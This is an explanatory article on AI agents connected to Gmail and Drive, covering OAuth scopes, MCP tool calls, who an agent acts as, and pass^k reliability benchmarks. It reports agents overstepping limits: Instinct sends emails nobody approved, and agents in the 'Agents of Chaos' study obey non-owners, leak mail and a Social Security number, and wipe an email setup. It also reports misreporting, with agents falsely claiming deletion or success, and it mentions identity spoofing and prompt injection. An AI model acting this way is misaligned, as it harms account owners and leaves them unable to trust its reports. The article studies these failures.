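# From Chat-Only Language Models to Agents with Access to Email and Cloud Storage

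## How a model that writes text comes to act on an account

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chat-only model displays its output in a chat window, and nothing else changes until the person reading it acts. Developers have since connected the same kind of model to mailboxes, cloud storage and other online services, so that its output can start operations there, such as sending a message or deleting a file. A model used this way is usually called an agent. It runs in a loop in which it requests an operation, receives the result and chooses the next step. By November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered assistants that could send email from a user's own account.

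The difference shows in a small request: "Reply to Anna and share the budget file with her."

A chat-only model can answer with a draft. The first draft is vague because the model has neither Anna's message nor the file. The user pastes in the message, gets a better draft and copies it into the mail program. Then the user finds the budget file, opens the sharing menu, types Anna's address and confirms. This is tedious, but the user handles every item before it has any effect, and so has a chance to catch mistakes. For example, if the draft mentions a spreadsheet that does not exist, the user finds out when looking for it.

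With a connected agent, the user types the same sentence and may approve a step or two. A minute later, the reply is in the Sent folder and Anna can open the file. This requires some preparation and, if all goes smoothly, six runs of the model.

### Connecting the account

Gmail and Google Drive each have an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs do much of what a person does by clicking. An API accepts a fixed list of requests, each in a fixed form. For example, OpenAI's *GPT Action Library* has a description of Gmail's API that developers can copy, in which a request to a path ending in `/messages` lists the messages in a user's mailbox.

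The provider, the company that hosts the mail or files, has to know that the user agreed to such requests. OAuth is the standard for arranging this without giving the application a password. The user signs in on the provider's page, sees what access the application is requesting, and agrees. The application then receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. The token permits only certain named sets of operations, called scopes. For Gmail, OpenAI lists one scope that ChatGPT requests, `gmail.modify`. A request outside the token's scopes fails, whatever the model has written. For instance, OpenAI warns that a user may be able to view a Drive file through ChatGPT but get an error when trying to update it, because the organization has approved the scope for reading but not the one for writing.

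The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, defines how an assistant finds out which operations a service offers and how it requests one. The service runs an MCP server, which offers the operations as tools, and the assistant contains an MCP client, which lists the tools and calls them. MCP mainly saves developers work, because a developer who builds one server for a mailbox can use it with any assistant that supports the standard. Developers can also pass tools to a model directly, without MCP. Nylas, a company that sells an email API, describes both methods and notes that they keep credentials away from the model in the same way.

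### The request, step by step

The assistant's software begins by giving the model a list of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification for this exchange, a tool definition includes a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool takes and the type of each. An invented definition for sharing a file might look like this:

```json
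{
  "name": "share_file",
  "description": "Give a person access to a file in the user's drive.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file_id": { "type": "string" },
      "email": { "type": "string" },
      "role": { "type": "string", "enum": ["reader", "editor"] }
    },
    "required": ["file_id", "email", "role"]
  }
}
```

The software puts this text into the model's input along with the user's request. The definition deliberately has no field for the user's account or access token. In the design Nylas recommends, the software fills in the account from the signed-in session, so the model cannot open someone else's mailbox by guessing an identifier.

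To answer Anna, the model first has to find her message, so it starts by outputting a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the tool searches mail and the argument is Anna's name. The client extracts the call from the model's output and passes it to the server, which turns it into an API request, attaches the token and sends it to the provider. In Nylas's version, the reply lists each matching message with its sender, subject and a snippet of roughly the first 100 characters. Whole messages would take up too much of the model's input, because one page of results can hold 200 of them.

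The client adds the result to the text the model has already received and runs the model again on the longer text. This is the loop. On the second run the model calls a tool that fetches the full thread, which gives it Anna's question and her address. On the third it searches the drive for "budget" and gets back, say, two files with similar names, each with an identifier. On the fourth it emits this call:

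```json
{
  "name": "share_file",
  "arguments": {
    "file_id": "f-7291",
    "email": "anna@example.com",
    "role": "reader"
  }
}
```

The string `f-7291` is the only link between this call and the earlier search, and the model had to copy it from the search result into the argument. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no session that records which file the conversation is about, and the specification's guidance on tools that depend on earlier calls relies on the model to carry the identifier forward. If the model copies the identifier of the other budget file, the software will share that file instead.

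Many assistants stop at this point and show the user the proposed call. This is a confirmation gate, a software check that holds an operation until a person approves it. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

Sharing the file may also fail. Suppose Anna works for another company and the user's employer blocks sharing outside the organization. The provider then refuses the request, and the server returns a result with an error flag and an explanation. The specification distinguishes this kind of error from malformed requests and calls to tools that do not exist. Clients should pass it to the model, because the explanation often contains enough information for the model to correct itself and try again. Here a retry would not help, but the model could ask the user what to do or tell Anna that the file will follow. It has these options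 because it tried to share the file before replying; otherwise, Anna would already have a message about a file she cannot open.

If the sharing succeeds, the model writes the reply on its fifth run. In Nylas, a reply is an ordinary send request that includes the identifier of the message it answers, which keeps both messages in one thread. Nylas sends the reply through the user's own mailbox, so Anna sees a message from the user. On the sixth run, the model writes a sentence or two without a tool call, so the software ends the loop and shows the text to the user.

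In all six runs the model only produced text, as it does in a chat window. Typing the `share_file` call above into a text editor would not share a file. The call has an effect because a client recognizes it, a server translates it, and a provider accepts the token that comes with it. The closing message to the user is also only text, so "I've shared the file" is good evidence only if the tool's result confirms that the file was shared.

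A company can therefore give an assistant a new power by adding a tool, without changing the model, and the email features of 2026 fit this pattern. In a June test for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT sent a message through the tester's connected account, while Gemini answered that it could not send messages directly and offered to help with drafting. Claude had worked with Gmail for some time before it could send messages. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported that Anthropic added that ability in August. Better models may have made the companies more willing to allow sending. But a model that can compose a reply and fill in a search form can also fill in a form for sending, which Claude did not have until August.

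### What counts as an action

It is often unclear whether reading a message counts as an agent "taking an action". A usable definition is that an operation is an action if it changes the state of the account or gives an outside party information or access that it lacked before. "Outside party" here means anyone other than the user, the provider and the assistant's maker.

Sending data to the model's maker does not count as an action here. When Claude reads a message in Gmail, the text travels from Google to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says the text stays on Anthropic's servers with the chat until the user deletes that chat. This is a real transfer of private data, but the user accepted it when connecting the account, and it happens at every read. If it counted, every operation would be an action, and the word would no longer distinguish some operations from others.

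Common mailbox and drive operations differ in whom they affect and whether the user can undo them, as follows.

| Operation | Whom it affects | Can the user undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search own mail or files | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Read a message or file | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Save a draft | The user | Yes, by deleting it |
| Label a message | The user | Yes, by removing the label |
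| Send a message | The recipients | No |
| Share a file | Whoever gains access | In part: the user can withdraw access, but cannot recall copies |
| Move to trash | The user, and others who use a shared file | Yes, until the trash empties |
| Delete permanently | The user, and others who use a shared file | No |

Under the definition, searching and reading are not actions, but the other six operations are. Sending needs the most care because it is routine and cannot be undone. Nylas advises developers never to let an autonomous model set the recipient without a check, since nobody can recall a message from the wrong inbox. Permanent deletion cannot be undone either, but it is easier to leave out. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory entry for Claude's connector, lists 24 tools, including `send_message`, `reply`, `forward` and `trash_message`, but none that permanently deletes a message. OpenAI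 lists deletion among the things ChatGPT can do to Drive files, which could refer to either of the last two rows.

MCP sorts tools slightly differently from the table. According to a post on the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can attach four labels to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. The third label, which has no counterpart in the table, matters if the connection drops before a result comes back. A client can safely repeat the call that shared the file, since Anna's access stays as it was, but repeating the send may give her two copies of the reply.

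The label for destructive changes is easy to misread. Its opposite is "additive", and the post advises server developers to mark additive operations as non-destructive. Sending an email is literally additive because it adds a message to two mailboxes and removes nothing. A developer could therefore honestly label a send tool non-destructive, and a client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would send the email without asking. The client would catch this case if it also checked the label for outside reach. When a server supplies no labels, the standard's defaults use the riskiest value for all four, though clients vary in how strictly they follow those defaults. A server can also mislabel its tools, by mistake or on purpose, so the standard treats the labels as hints that clients should not trust unless they trust the server.

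OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* is closer to the table. It says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email and changing sharing settings, but also creating a file, which affects nobody else and is quick to reverse. This is broader than the table suggests, but erring on the side of more review is probably sensible for a company writing one rule for many different services.

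Some operations test the definition harder than these.

Saving a draft is an action, though about the mildest there is, because it adds something to the mailbox. Some people would prefer to call the draft mere text because nobody has received it. But if several colleagues share the mailbox, they can all see the draft and any of them can send it.

Microsoft's Copilot can mark Outlook messages as read or unread on request, according to a copy of Microsoft's customer notice in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Marking a message as read is a small change, but it counts as an action. The user can reverse it with one click. However, many people use the unread mark to track which messages they still need to deal with, and a user who no longer sees the mark has no reason to look for the message and restore it. The "yes" in the undo column therefore holds only if the user learns that the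 change happened.

**A search query sent to an outside service** can disclose private information, whereas searching one's own mailbox tells the provider nothing new about the mail. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web search queries. Suppose Anna's message names a small firm that the user's company is quietly planning to buy, and the user asks for background on it. The firm's name then goes out in a query. The search changes nothing in the account, so a developer could truthfully label the tool read-only. It is still an action under the definition, because an outside party has received information that nobody can take back. The definition needs its second half to cover such leaks, which a test for changes in the account would miss.

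A user can send an assistant's draft without reading it. Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* describes how the assistant in the business version of Gemini fills in a form with the recipients, subject and body, which the user then edits and sends by clicking Send. If the user clicks without reading, then under the definition the assistant only prepared a draft and the user performed the irreversible action. But Anna receives exactly the message she would have received from an agent with no gate. ChatGPT allows something similar. TechRadar's tester clicked "Details" to see the exact email before clicking "Allow", a step that a hurried user could skip. Who clicked may matter for assigning responsibility, but when estimating how often wrong messages will go out, it is safer to count a draft that is one click from sending as a send.

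Another tool on Claude's list, `create_filter`, does not fit the table well. It sets up a rule that Gmail applies to mail as it arrives, for instance by moving everything from one sender out of the inbox. The rule affects only the user and can be deleted, but it keeps working after the conversation ends, on messages that did not exist when the user approved it, and deleting it does not undo what it has already done to those messages. The list has a tool for viewing filters but none for deleting them, so the user has to do that.

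### What the leading assistants can do now

All four of the large makers have passed the point of drafting only.

According to Anthropic, Claude can search, read, draft, send, reply to and forward email in Gmail, and share, move and trash files in Drive. By default, Claude asks before it sends a message or shares, moves or trashes a file. In a setting called Auto mode, it can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

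ChatGPT can read and send email in Gmail, and it can create, share, move and delete files in Drive. Users can choose permission levels ranging from asking every time to allowing everything, though OpenAI leaves the last option out of the standard account-wide menu. In June, ChatGPT could not attach a file to an email.

Google's equivalent is Tasks, a mode of the Gemini app that began in May 2026 as Gemini Spark and was renamed in October, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026). It has been free in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan, since 17 November, when *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the change. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* lists drafting replies, sending emails and sorting incoming messages among its uses. Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks &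 workflows in Gemini Apps*, adds renaming and deleting Drive files, and describes Gemini asking for confirmation before it sends communications or modifies data. Google describes much narrower abilities for ordinary Gemini chats, which can find and summarize mail and files but cannot move Drive content between folders.

Microsoft began letting early-access customers draft, edit and send Outlook mail inside Copilot Chat on 9 March 2026. According to another Microsoft notice that itelio reproduces, the wider release started in May and the feature is on by default for licensed users.

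In two of these products, the loop can also start without anyone typing a request. Gemini can run tasks on a schedule or in response to an event, and eligible ChatGPT users can set up a task that starts whenever a matching message reaches their Gmail inbox. If an action in the ChatGPT task needs approval, the task waits for the user. Google warns that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action.

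## Whose permissions the agent uses

A scheduled task that runs while its user is asleep still needs permission to open the mailbox. The user granted that permission on a consent screen, perhaps months earlier. The grant determines which account the agent can use and what it can do there, and the user's later requests don't change it.

### From consent to revocation

The developer first registers the application with the provider, which issues it an identifier and usually a secret. When a user chooses to connect Gmail, the application opens Google's sign-in page in the browser and passes Google its identifier, the scopes it is requesting and the address to which Google should return the user. Google then shows the consent screen.

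If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the application's address with an authorization code attached. The application must exchange this code for an access token in a separate request to Google before it can open the mailbox. The code works only once and expires within minutes. The exchange is a separate step because an address in the browser can end up in the browsing history or reach another program on the same computer. To make a stolen code useless, the application also has to prove that it is the program that started the process. It can do this with its secret or with PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). With PKCE, the application generates a random value at the start, sends Google only a scrambled version, and later sends the original along with the code.

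FlowMail's *technical details* describe this arrangement in a small email program for the Mac. FlowMail uses PKCE for both Gmail and Outlook. It runs a temporary server on the user's computer to receive the returning browser, with a 30-second limit, and keeps the token exchange separate from the code that draws the window.

Google's access tokens last about an hour. With only an access token, an agent that summarizes mail every morning would need the user's consent every morning, so an application can also obtain a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. It can keep doing this for months or years without involving the user. Whoever stores the refresh token therefore has lasting access to the account, and in some products a third company stores it.

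The user can revoke the grant on Google's account page, or the application can ask Google to revoke it when the user clicks "Disconnect". The refresh token then stops working, and so does the current access token, sometimes after a short delay. But a "Disconnect" button could also just stop the application from using a token that is still valid, so Google's account page is the safer place to check.

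Some users skip OAuth and give the agent a password. Instinct is an invite-only assistant that people message by text or WhatsApp. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) says users can give it usernames and passwords so that it can sign in to other accounts for them. A password has no scopes, and the usual way to revoke it is to change it.

### What each scope would allow

Google divides access to Gmail and Drive into many scopes. The main ones would have these effects on the request to reply to Anna and share the budget file.

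| Scope | What it permits | What the agent could do for Anna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gmail.readonly` | Search and read all mail | Find her message and show a draft in the chat |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail, but read none | Write to her, if the user supplies her address and question |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | The same, or leave a draft in the mailbox |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, draft, send, label and trash mail | Find her message and reply |
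| Full mailbox | All of the above, plus permanent deletion | Find her message and reply |
| `drive.readonly` | Search and read all files | Find the budget file, but not share it |
| `drive.file` | Use files that the application created or the user opened with it | Share the budget file, once the user has picked it |
| `drive` | Read, change, share and delete all the user's files | Find the budget file and share it |

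No Gmail scope allows an app to save drafts but not send email, so a company that promises an assistant that only drafts has to enforce that limit in its own software. Anthropic does this by giving Claude separate tools for drafting and sending. Until Claude gained the sending tools in August, presumably only their absence prevented it from sending email.

Developers also tend to request broad access for convenience. FlowMail requests `gmail.readonly` for reading, `gmail.send` for sending and `gmail.modify` for archiving and trashing, although `gmail.modify` already covers reading and sending. Instinct's connection to Google Workspace covers Calendar, Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks, while Anna's request needs only Gmail and Drive.

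The choice between `drive.file` and `drive` matters most here. With `drive`, the agent can access every file in the user's drive, so it could share either of the two budget files. With `drive.file`, the user has to pick the file first, so the model can't choose the wrong one. The drawback is that the user has to find the file, which is one of the chores the agent was supposed to take over.

Narrow scopes can also allow more in combination than they do separately. An agent with `drive.readonly` cannot share the budget file, but if it can also send mail, it can copy the figures into its reply. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem between two Android apps. One can read a user's Gmail credentials and the other has internet access, so together they can leak credentials that neither could leak alone.

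### Acting as the user, as a service or as itself

So far the agent has acted as the user, as consumer assistants usually do. The token belongs to the user's account, so Google's log records the user as the person who shared the file. The log may also identify the application. If it doesn't, an administrator investigating the wrong budget file cannot tell whether the user or the agent shared it. The agent's mistakes can affect anything the user can access within the token's scopes. For a long-serving employee, this may include years of mail and many folders owned by colleagues.

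A company may instead run one agent for everybody through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Employees can share files with its address as they would with a colleague. If the agent then shares the budget file with Anna, the log names the service account and not the employee who made the request, so the company needs its own records to find out who asked. A mistake can affect any file that anyone has shared with the agent. The agent may also answer one employee's question with a passage from a file that only another employee was supposed to see.

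Mail makes service accounts riskier. A Google service account has no Gmail mailbox, so an administrator must approve domain-wide delegation before it can handle employees' mail. This delegation lets the account obtain tokens for any user in the organization. When the agent opens an employee's mailbox, the log records the access as the employee's own. A wrong user identifier can lead the agent to open the wrong person's mail, and anyone who steals the account's key can open every user's mail within the approved scopes.

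Under the third arrangement, the agent has its own account, with its own address and files. Before the agent can share the budget file with Anna, the user has to share it with the agent as an editor, because viewers cannot give others access. Anna receives a message from the agent's address, and the agent's name appears in the log. The agent's mistakes can affect only what people have given it or sent to it.

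For work inside a company, the third arrangement produces the clearest log and probably limits the damage from a single mistake the most. But it takes more work to set up, and the agent's access grows as people forward it mail and share folders with it to save time. Strangers can also email the agent, because it has its own address.

### The confused deputy

Under any of these arrangements, someone without access to a file can try to get it by asking the agent. Computer scientists call an agent that complies a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Ji and colleagues give the example of a phone app that lacks permission to read the phone's location and gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission. The phone app does this without breaking into the settings app or stealing a credential.

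Ji and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which one agent misleads another, but it also fits a mailbox agent and an outside correspondent. If Anna writes, "Please also send me the salary list," and the agent does, Google receives a valid token with the right scope and a well-formed request to share a file, with nothing to indicate that the idea came from Anna.

A scope cannot prevent this, because it limits the kind of operation and not the reason for it. Ji and colleagues define *T_q* as the minimal set of calls needed to fulfil a user's request *q*. A call *τ* is privilege escalation, meaning that it goes beyond the authority the task requires, if it is not in that set (*τ* ∉ *T_q*). The arguments count as part of the call. In Anna's case, the set holds the five calls that answered her, one of which shares file `f-7291` with her as a reader. Sharing the same file with her as an editor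 or sharing the other budget file falls outside the set, although the same token permits all three calls.

The definition is useful for describing a failure after it happens, but it is hard to enforce in advance. The user grants the scopes before making any request, so the scopes cannot depend on *q*. Even after the user makes the request, somebody has to work out the set from a sentence that does not say which budget file the user means. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by having an all-knowing "oracle" supply the set in their model.

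Their analysis also assumes that agents exceed their authority only when an adversary prompts them to. This keeps a study of attacks manageable, but users of Instinct have reported unauthorized actions with no apparent adversary. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, who wrote that Instinct "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". Stanton then disconnected her email. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes working on a reply to a company's PR representative, which Instinct sent before Bhatia had approved the final text. Neither message did any harm. Both were presumably within the access the users had granted, since permission to send email also covers unfinished messages.

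### When other people can write to the agent

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so an agent that handles mail will receive requests from people who have no authority over it. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what agents do with such requests (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, and the agents had email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. The researchers did not restrict the agents' tools, so the agents could run commands on their machines and edit their own operating instructions.

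For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. In the study's terms, an agent's owner is the person who configures it and can revoke its permissions, and everyone else who talks to it is a non-owner.

Non-owners got a lot from the agents just by asking. The two Claude agents, Mira and Doug, carried out most of one non-owner's requests, including running commands and transferring files, even when a request had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. Doug refused a non-owner's request to meet Doug's owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

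The largest leak of mail came from Ash, one of the Kimi agents. A non-owner accused Ash of a privacy breach, and Ash apologized. The non-owner then said that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking. When the non-owner asked for the text as well, Ash supplied nine unrelated emails.

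In another test, the researchers planted a fictional owner's bank details, medical information and Social Security number in a mailbox that the agent Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a non-owner asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything, including the number. The refusal seems to have depended on how sensitive the request sounded. Checking who was asking would have stopped both requests.

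In one case, a non-owner told Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. After asking for and receiving confirmation twice, it wiped its local email setup, which had taken a long time to install and which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on Proton's website.

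Ash did ask before doing something drastic, as a careful agent should, but it asked the non-owner, who had no authority over the mailbox, so asking protected nobody. The case also shows that leaving out a tool may not remove the power a developer wants to withhold. Ash had no delete tool, but it could run commands on its machine, and it used them to do something worse. An assistant limited to a fixed list of mail tools could not have done that.

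These results show that such failures happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate rates, and the agents had far more freedom than a typical commercial assistant. Many commercial assistants also take typed instructions only from their user, so a stranger would have to reach them through email or a shared file. Still, the non-owners in these cases mostly used ordinary conversation, and agents built on two different models complied.

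The agent should take instructions only from its owner, but it would be useless for email if it ignored everyone else, because email consists largely of other people's requests. A more workable rule is to treat a message from anyone else as information about what that person wants, and to let the owner decide what to do about it. When Anna asks about the budget, the agent shares a file with her because the owner asked it to. If she also wants the salary list, the agent should tell the owner. The owner can allow some things in advance, such as telling colleagues which afternoons are free.

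The rule depends on reliably recognizing the owner. Shapira and colleagues warn against mistaking a displayed identity for verified authority, and they list identity spoofing among the weaknesses they found. The rule also depends on the model distinguishing the owner's words from everyone else's, although it receives both as text. Prompt injection exploits the model's difficulty in making that distinction.

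### Disconnecting Instinct

An owner can revoke the agent's access, but the agent may still have data it stored earlier. In August 2026, Claire Vo, an early tester of Instinct, disconnected it from her Google account. Hours later she received another summary of her inbox. The AI Downside, a commentary site that draws partly on TechCrunch's reporting, says that when she asked what had happened, the bot told her it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

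Either Instinct could still read Vo's Gmail, or it was summarizing copies it had made earlier. The second explanation is more likely, and The AI Downside favors it. Applications commonly keep copies to make searches fast, and revoking a token doesn't affect those copies because the application can read them without contacting Google. The bot's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model can produce a plausible account of a system even with little information about it. A better test would be whether the summary mentioned any mail that arrived after she disconnected Gmail.

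Another tester's experience also suggests that Instinct stored copies. Peter Yang said that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until its developers added a tool to do so, after public complaints. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously.

Under Instinct's privacy policy, revoking access and deleting data are separate steps. The company revised the policy on 26 August, two days after TechCrunch's report. Users can revoke access by telling the agent or by disconnecting in the settings. To remove what Instinct has already collected from Google, they can request deletion or delete their Instinct account. In October, Bhatia likewise wrote that disconnecting Gmail left the stored emails in place until the user requested their deletion through a dashboard. The article links to a post by Vo for this, so it is not independent confirmation. The policy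 also rules out training AI models on data received from Google Workspace, whose own terms restrict what applications may do with that data.

Revocation also leaves the agent's past actions in place. Anna can still open the budget file, because her access is a setting on the file and doesn't depend on the agent's token. A mail filter the agent created keeps sorting new messages for the same reason. A user who wants to end both the agent's access and its lasting effects has to revoke the grant at Google, ask the company to delete its copies, and look through the account for whatever the agent set up.

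## Doing the task correctly every time

Even an agent that has exactly the access it needs and takes instructions only from its owner can make mistakes on a task it has done correctly before, because a language model can produce different output from the same input. For example, the agent may reply to Anna and share the right budget file on Monday, then share the wrong one on Tuesday when given the same request and the same mailbox.

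An agent that succeeds at a task once has the ability to do it, but it is reliable only if it succeeds on every repetition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, defines consistency as success on all repeated trials, including the correct lasting state and no collateral effects. By that standard, an agent asked to share the budget file with Anna fails if it also shares the file with her whole department.

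### Two ways to count the same runs

To measure both properties, researchers run an agent on the same task *n* times and count the *c* runs that succeed. From these counts, they estimate what would happen to someone who ran the task *k* times. The chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

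pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. For a benchmark with many tasks, researchers average the result across tasks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools, does this with pass^k.

Take an agent that succeeded on six of eight runs, and let *k* be 2. The eight runs form 28 possible pairs. Both runs failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. Both succeeded in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. The agent looks almost perfect by the first measure and little better than a coin toss by the second. (Squaring its 75% success rate would give 0.56. That shortcut runs slightly high on average when there are few runs.)

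The choice between the two depends on whether someone can discard the failures. A programmer can generate several versions of a function, test them and keep one that works, so pass@k is a fair guide for that task. But a bad reply can't be discarded once the agent has sent it to Anna. For email and file sharing, pass^k is more useful, although a small *k* still overstates how reliable the agent would be over a year. A task that runs every working day runs about 250 times a year, and an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of completing all of those runs without an error.

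### Why long tasks fail more often, and when they don't

The same multiplication applies within a single run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

This assumes that the steps are independent, which they usually aren't. An agent that picks the wrong budget file will then share that file, describe it in the reply and name it in the closing message, so one mistake makes three later steps wrong. When errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs have no errors, so the true success rate can be higher than 82% with the same total number of errors.

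The calculation also treats every error as final, but an agent can follow a failed search with a better one. If it notices and repairs half its errors, each step effectively goes right 99.5% of the time and the task succeeds about 90% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, the task succeeds 98% of the time. This works only if the error leaves a visible sign and the agent can still undo it. If it has emailed the wrong Anna, for example, it can apologize but can't take the email back.

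Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, found a weaker link between task length and failure than the simple calculation suggests. They divided their tasks into thirds by the average number of turns models took. Success generally fell as tasks got longer, but the longest third was not clearly harder than the middle one, and two of the best models did better on it. Li and colleagues suspect that models often failed because they stopped before looking at enough of the available information. They also found no significant link between a model's overall success and how often its tool calls returned errors, perhaps because error messages help a model work out how a tool behaves. Still, most models did worse in runs with tool errors, so they were far from recovering from every error.

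### What goes wrong in a live account

The request "Remind everyone who hasn't answered my budget email" leaves more room for error than the reply to Anna. Suppose twelve colleagues have not answered.

The agent first searches for the replies. APIs return long lists in pages, and the agent has to request each page separately. If it reads only the first, it misses the older replies and adds people who answered last week to its list of those who haven't. A chat-only model working from an incomplete list would make the same mistake, but the user would see the names before anything went out and might remember that Anna had answered. Fetching everything at once doesn't fully solve the problem, because Li and colleagues found that most models succeeded less often in runs where a tool returned an overlong result.

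Next, the agent has to match names to addresses. In a sales example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database also contains Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. A spreadsheet lists the customer's tier twice, and an agent that reads the outdated row will notify the wrong team. The user can correct such a mistake in a draft, but once the message is sent, the wrong team knows about the deal.

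If the connection drops while the agent is sending an email, retrying may send a duplicate, as with the reply to Anna, while giving up may leave a colleague without a reminder. The agent can check the Sent folder before retrying or, if the service supports it, attach an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request. With drafts, the worst result is an extra copy that the user can delete.

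Providers limit how many requests or messages an account can send in a given period, so the agent might send nine reminders before the provider refuses the tenth. The agent should then wait and send the rest later. Reaching the account's limit may also keep the user from sending other mail, whereas a limit that interrupts drafting only delays the text.

Agents also leave lists unfinished without such an obstacle. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes models that process only some of the items in a list, for example 12 emails, and then write a summary as if they had handled them all. If the task was to write drafts, a user who receives nine can ask for the other three. But if the agent has already sent nine reminders, repeating the request will send those nine people a second one, so somebody first has to work out who still needs a reminder.

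Finally, the agent may report that it has reminded everyone when it hasn't. Shepard and Salimans found that Anthropic's Opus declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A false claim about a draft does little damage because the user has the draft, but the user of a connected agent may read only its closing message.

### Tests on office tools

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which a model plays a customer and an agent handles the request using a company's tools and rules. *τ-bench* compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct one. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%. Those scores are out of date, but newer benchmarks still use pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor called τ²-bench to Southeast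 Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to show how much of an agent's success remains when tasks are repeated. CAR-bench, another benchmark for agents, scores entries by pass^3 and shows single-run success only for comparison.

Li and colleagues' test, Toolathlon, is closer to an assistant's daily work, with 108 tasks across 32 applications, including email, calendars and spreadsheets. In one task, the agent finds homework in email attachments, runs each student's program and enters a grade in the course software. If a student has submitted more than one version, the agent must use the latest. The instructions are often vague, as real requests are. A script for each task checks the final state of the applications.

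Li and colleagues ran each model three times. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported results on a revised version of the benchmark, Toolathlon-Verified, using the same protocol. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of tasks.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
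| GPT-5 (2025) | 30.6% | 18 | 29 | 61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) | 38.6% | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 74.7% | 71 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 79.9% | 77 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 80.6% | 79 | 15 | 14 |

Opus 5 solved 73% of the tasks in all three runs. If it had had the same 80.6% chance on every task, that figure would have been about 52%. Its failures were concentrated in tasks that it never solved, which helps users because they can learn not to give it such tasks. By *SEATauBench*'s ratio, it kept 91% of its average success rate when it had to solve each task three times, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some of the improvement may come from the revision, in which people reviewed the tasks and checking scripts, or from Anthropic's use of its own software to run the models. But the jump from 22 tasks to 79 is probably too large for these changes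 to explain most of it.

Anthropic's scores are also about three points higher than the public leaderboard's for the two models it compares. According to Anthropic, the difference comes entirely from runs in which the benchmark's software recorded no activity by the agent (11 of 324 runs for Opus 4.8). Leaving those runs out makes sense when comparing models, but a user waiting for a reminder to go out would count them as failures.

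Opus 5 also passed 85.8% of tasks on MCP Atlas, which uses real MCP servers. This score is weaker evidence of how well the model makes changes to an account because, according to Li and colleagues, MCP Atlas does not check the final state of the applications. MCPMark does, but it covers only five applications and gives agents much more detailed instructions than Toolathlon does.

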